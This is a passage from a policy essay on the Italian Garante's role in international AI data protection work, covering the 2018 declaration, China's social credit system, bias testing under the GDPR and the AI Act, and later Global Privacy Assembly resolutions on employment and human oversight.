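The case for putting enforcement first is strong. Authorities have limited staff, so work on new principles leaves less time for complaints. A company can also show the public a voluntary code instead of complying with the law. Mevaluate, the company behind the reputation scores, had its own ethics committee, and the Garante still found serious faults in its consent and security. Authorities were not yet applying existing law to AI everywhere. Two of the largest fines Soro reported in 2020, of more than €27 million and €11 million, were for telemarketing.

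In *La relazione del Garante della privacy bella e impossibile* (2017), Vita called Soro's annual speech "beautiful" but "impossible", because he thought the legal tools behind it, though advanced for their time, would prove ineffective. He was writing about the rules in force before the GDPR. The GDPR brought much higher fines, so part of his criticism is out of date, but higher fines do not help when the law does not cover the harm.

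Soro put data protection law first, but in the same speech he raised two cases where ethics is useful because that law does not settle the question. Data protection law can require a fertility clinic to use accurate data and protect its patients' records, but it cannot settle whether the clinic should use a prediction to choose which embryo gets a chance to develop. The GDPR also does not govern military operations, including the use of robots on the battlefield.

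Soro could put the law first because Europe had a strong data protection law. The Conference also included authorities from countries with weaker or newer laws. A regulator there might have little to enforce against an AI system, but could at least use common principles to argue for better legislation. In its *Annual Report 2017 Executive Summary* (2018), the EDPS set a larger aim for the Brussels conference, which was to prepare the authorities to become leading guides to the responsible development of AI.

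Supplementing the law with ethics is thus easier to defend than relying on either alone, provided that the ethics adds duties and doesn't replace any. The declaration mostly meets this condition, since it repeats many legal rights and adds to them. But because it has no sanctions, its legal duties and ethical advice look much alike, and a company could follow only the easier parts of both. The demand from Tunis was a reasonable safeguard against that.

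### The Chinese citizen score

Soro's most dramatic example was also his least accurate. In January 2019 he said that China's social credit system was still voluntary but would become compulsory in 2020. He said it would score citizens on their purchases, the company they keep and what they post online. According to Soro, a high score would make services easier to use, while a low one would bar people from credit, insurance, certain professions and even welfare.

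No compulsory national score of this kind came into force in 2020. The date probably comes from a 2014 Chinese government plan, which set 2020 as the target for building the basic parts of a social credit system. In practice, courts and government agencies keep blacklists, some cities have run their own points schemes, and much of the system concerns whether companies obey regulations. The best-known score that drew on people's purchases and social contacts was Sesame Credit, an optional commercial service. Soro seems to have treated these separate schemes as one, a common mistake in Western accounts at the time.

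Parts of his description are accurate. Chinese courts keep a blacklist of people who fail to comply with judgments, who can be barred from buying plane and high-speed train tickets and from sending their children to expensive private schools. Local authorities have also publicly displayed debtors' identities. He was also right that China lacked a strong general privacy law in early 2019. It adopted one in 2021, though the state kept wide powers to use personal data.

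In May 2019 Soro still spoke of the "life on points" of the Chinese but no longer said that the score would become compulsory. He described a system that penalises undesirable behaviour and can exclude people from certain schools. This was closer to the truth, but he did not correct his earlier claim. The score was supposed to become compulsory in 2020. In June of that year, Soro warned Italians against drifting from South Korea's pandemic response towards China's "totalitarian biosurveillance", but did not mention the score.

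The mistake weakens his account of China more than his objection to scoring people. Others objected to scoring at the time without relying on a prediction about 2020. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a civil society text issued in Brussels on 23 October 2018, the same place and date as the declaration, would forbid any national government to keep a general-purpose score on its citizens. Nardelli (2018), who shared the text on an Italian mailing list two weeks later in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, was most curious about this point. The declaration has no such ban, although scoring was the subject that alarmed Soro most.

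## What came of the declaration, and what did the Garante do in the follow-up?

The declaration's permanent working group held its first call in January 2019. The CNIL, the EDPS and the Hong Kong authority co-chaired the group, and the EDPS also ran the secretariat. The Garante, which had written the declaration with the CNIL and the EDPS, was an ordinary member. The ICDPPC reported that 19 members and observers had taken part or asked to join by the summer.

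The group drew up a programme of ten items for 2019 to 2021, and the Garante had one of them. The EDPS took three: a collection of guidelines, a collection of real cases and a statement on how ethics, human rights and data protection relate. Hong Kong summarised the consultation and worked with Canada on people's accountability for AI systems. The CNIL was to explain why sustainable growth needs data protection and, with Greece, to survey the authorities' expertise. Two items, on the human and environmental resources that AI uses and on inequality, had no leader, and some members were unsure how to address those subjects from a data protection perspective.

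### An analysis that became a framework

The Italian task was to analyse the risk to data protection, and especially to data minimisation, if people demanded as much personal data as possible on the grounds of "eliminating" bias and discrimination. The quotation marks are in the programme, presumably because its drafters doubted that more data would have that effect. The programme named the German federal and Argentine authorities as possible partners and set the Conference's 2020 meeting as the deadline.

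Soro still chaired the Garante when it took on this work. The subject suited him, since he had often warned about biased algorithms, but the programme names only institutions, not individuals. The division of work was somewhat provisional because members were still deciding what to contribute and the group had not asked the Conference to endorse the programme.

The deadline passed without a draft. Italy and Germany had prepared a first draft by April 2021, according to the *Quarterly Stocktake from the GPA's Working Groups* (2021), published by the Global Privacy Assembly, as the Conference was now called. Soro had left by then. The task had grown to cover risks to society as a whole, ways of managing them, sustainability and global inequality, probably because the group had folded its two items that had no leader into the Italian one. The group was short of staff, and in the same update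 it reported no progress on the CNIL's growth item "due to a lack of resources".

The result appeared in 2022 as the Global Privacy Assembly's *Risks for Rights and Freedoms of Individuals Posed by Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which proposes a general risk management framework. The paper does not name the authorities that drafted it. Italy and Germany wrote the first draft, but other members were invited to join them, so nobody can safely attribute any particular sentence in the final text to the Garante.

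The framework sets out a procedure for everyone involved in an AI system, from designers to users. They first describe what the system does, whose data it uses and where it will operate. They then identify possible harms and rate each by likelihood and severity. Finally, they choose measures to reduce the risk, and repeat the assessment whenever the system or its surroundings change. A program that recommends a product in a shop needs a different assessment from one that helps diagnose illness. Digital Europe and AmCham EU had asked for this kind of distinction in the consultation.

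The framework also describes dangerous uses more specifically than the declaration does. The Assembly warned that "social scoring" can lead to discrimination and conflict with human dignity, and that recognising people by their faces or gait in public places can be highly problematic. Soro had raised both subjects, but they were common concerns in Europe by 2022, and the European Commission had proposed restricting both in 2021.

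### What 1,000 applicants can show

The original Italian question takes up only a few lines of the framework. A made-up example helps show what the dispute was about.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer that uses software to choose whom to interview. Of these, 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B. The software selects 270 people from group A and 15 from group B.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
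|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Group B | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 285 | 28.5% |

Members of group B are half as likely to get an interview. But an employer that hasn't recorded who belongs to which group sees only the last row, and 28.5% looks unremarkable. The gap does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups might differ in a qualification the job really requires. Without group records, however, the employer has no reason to look for an explanation.

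Industry's case is strongest on this point. CIPL wanted developers to have larger data sets and access to sensitive data such as gender, race and health. It also wanted principle 6 to encourage the sharing of such sensitive data. AIG wanted the principle to require "diverse" data, and AmCham EU wanted companies to be able to move large data sets across borders.

These requests are for different things. The employer in the example needs one more fact about each applicant. Records on another 9,000 unlabelled people would only give it a more precise overall rate, and it doesn't need the applicants' browsing histories.

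The amount of data does matter when a group is very small. If only ten people from group B had applied and one had succeeded, the employer could not have concluded much, since a result that low would occur about 15% of the time even if everyone had a 30% chance. More data on group B would help both to test and to train the software. That justifies collecting specific data about a group with too few examples, but not collecting everything about everyone.

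The Global Privacy Assembly replied in the framework that maximising the data collected is not in itself a "silver-bullet" solution to bias. It recommended choosing training data carefully, checking the system's output continuously and using anonymised or synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). This reply is correct but incomplete. If past managers rejected good candidates from group B, a larger archive of their decisions contains more of the same prejudice.

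But the reply addresses only the weaker half of industry's argument. The Assembly wanted regular checks for discrimination but didn't explain where the checker would get the group labels. Synthetic data would only partly help. A developer could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's group and compare the results, but this would not show what had happened to the 1,000 real applications.

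Data minimisation allows whatever data the purpose needs, and testing for bias can be a legitimate purpose, so the principle does not rule out the labels. The greater obstacle in Europe is Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Article 9 does not cover gender, so an employer can compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups.

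### The AI Act's exception for testing

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses this problem in Article 10. It allows developers of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, to use sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it to anyone else, delete it once they have corrected the bias and record why they needed it. Article 10 therefore allows the labels CIPL wanted for testing, but not the free sharing of sensitive data.

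The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and extending the exception to other AI systems. Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, reported that the Act's transparency rules and the EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. Their list did not include the high-risk rules, which had probably been postponed. It is less clear whether legislators also widened the exception.

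Where the exception does not yet apply, a developer has to rely on another one in the GDPR. Explicit consent is the obvious choice, but it works badly in recruitment because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them.

### Work, and the Garante as a main sponsor

The Garante had a more prominent role in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023), as one of three main sponsors alongside the British authority and the German federal authority. The CNIL and the EDPS were among the co-sponsors. By then, Stanzione had replaced Soro as the Garante's president.

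The Assembly wanted employers to tell workers and unions about an AI system before introducing it, and to let workers obtain a recorded, meaningful human review of a decision. It recognised that consent has limits where one side has more power, and thought employers should in most cases be forbidden from using AI to infer workers' emotions.

An explanatory note cites Amazon, which had reportedly abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. Deleting the gender column is not enough to prevent such bias, because a program can infer gender from other words. The note also cites the Garante's fines on food delivery companies, whose automated scores decided which riders got delivery slots and shut some out of work. Soro had raised the riders' situation in 2018, three years before his successors imposed the fines.

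The resolution made little progress on the question Italy was given in 2019. One point requires data minimisation, and another requires training data that represents the people on whom the employer will use the system. The Assembly did not explain what to do when the two requirements conflict.

A narrower version of the question later returned to the working group's agenda. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024) includes a project on discrimination in insurance, intended to find out what members think about using sensitive data and possibly lead to a common position, but nobody had volunteered to lead it. The project still had no leader in July 2025, when the group postponed it to its next programme, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence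 Report* (2025). The group also listed the implementation of the employment resolution, led by the British authority with Italy and Germany, but reported no results.

### What counts as human oversight

In 2024 the Garante and the Mexican authority were supporting Canada's work on human review of automated decisions. Canada turned this work into a proposal, which the regulators adopted in Seoul in September 2025 (EDPS, *Global Privacy Assembly 2025*, 2025). The final text, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), lists Canada as sponsor and 13 co-sponsors, including the CNIL and the EDPS but not the Garante. The text records only one abstention, by the US Federal Trade Commission, so the Garante's absence from the list is no sign that it opposed the resolution. It may have contributed only at the drafting stage.

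The resolution addresses how to stop human intervention from becoming a formality, a problem Soro had left open. The Assembly distinguished oversight, which takes place throughout the decision-making process, from review, which takes place afterwards when someone complains. An overseer needs the authority to overrule the machine without fear of reprisal, enough time and expertise, and access to the relevant information. The organisation should judge overseers by how carefully they work, not by which decision they reach.

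It should also test the overseers, for example by slipping in decisions known to be wrong and seeing whether they notice. This is a practical way to counter "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, because an official who approves everything would fail the test.

The Assembly admitted that oversight cannot repair a badly designed system, and that when a machine makes huge numbers of decisions, people cannot check every one and may have to examine samples instead. In the hiring example, someone who reviews rejected applications one at a time may also find each rejection reasonable and never notice that group B succeeds half as often. The Assembly recommended looking for patterns in decisions that overseers overturn or get wrong, but only someone who has the group labels can see a pattern across groups.

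At the same meeting the Garante co-sponsored an Australian text, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which concerns training AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) saw it as an example of regulators working out how established data protection principles apply to AI, and quoted a passage on safeguards against attempts to extract personal data from a trained model.

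### Back in Brussels

The Global Privacy Assembly returned to Brussels for its 48th conference, scheduled for 16 to 19 November 2026. More than one working group now dealt with AI, and the resolution on AI in education came from a separate group on digital education, chaired by the CNIL, the French authority. The CNIL's *AI and Education* lists the resolution's 11 principles, including strict purpose limitation, privacy by design and the best interests of the child. The Assembly also adopted resolutions on privacy-enhancing technologies, on data protection in the fight against money laundering, and on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

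Privacy-enhancing technologies let people analyse data while exposing less of it, and some could help with the Italian problem. For instance, an employer might learn each group's selection rate without seeing any applicant's ethnicity. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reported that the Assembly's resolutions help set international standards, though, like the declaration, they are not binding.

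### Common principles, but from governments

The declaration's call for common international principles has been partly met, mostly by other bodies. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019. Its principles overlap with much of the declaration, including on human rights, transparency and accountability, and add the safety and robustness of systems. They are not binding either, but governments have committed to them, which the declaration could not achieve. The OECD's experts had begun work before the Brussels vote, so the declaration did not start that process. The regulators have since cited the OECD text in the 2022 framework and the 2025 resolution on oversight.

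The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, went further by opening a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on the first day. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, leaves them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, and does not cover national defence.

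The AI Act is the strictest of the three, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but it is EU law, not a global agreement. It also sets some of the "boundaries on certain uses" that the declaration did not specify. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring by companies and governments when the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated area of life.

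The Garante wanted to enforce the AI Act in Italy. In March 2024 Stanzione asked parliament and the government to give it that role, citing the Garante's independence and its experience with automated decisions (*Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a*, 2024). He argued that a separate authority would create conflicts over powers and duplicate the burden on citizens and companies. Law 132 of September 2025 instead made the national cybersecurity agency the main supervisor and put the agency for digital Italy, AgID, in charge of accrediting the bodies that assess AI systems. Both agencies are closer to the government than the Garante is. The Garante kept its existing powers over personal data, so it can still act against an AI system that breaks the GDPR.
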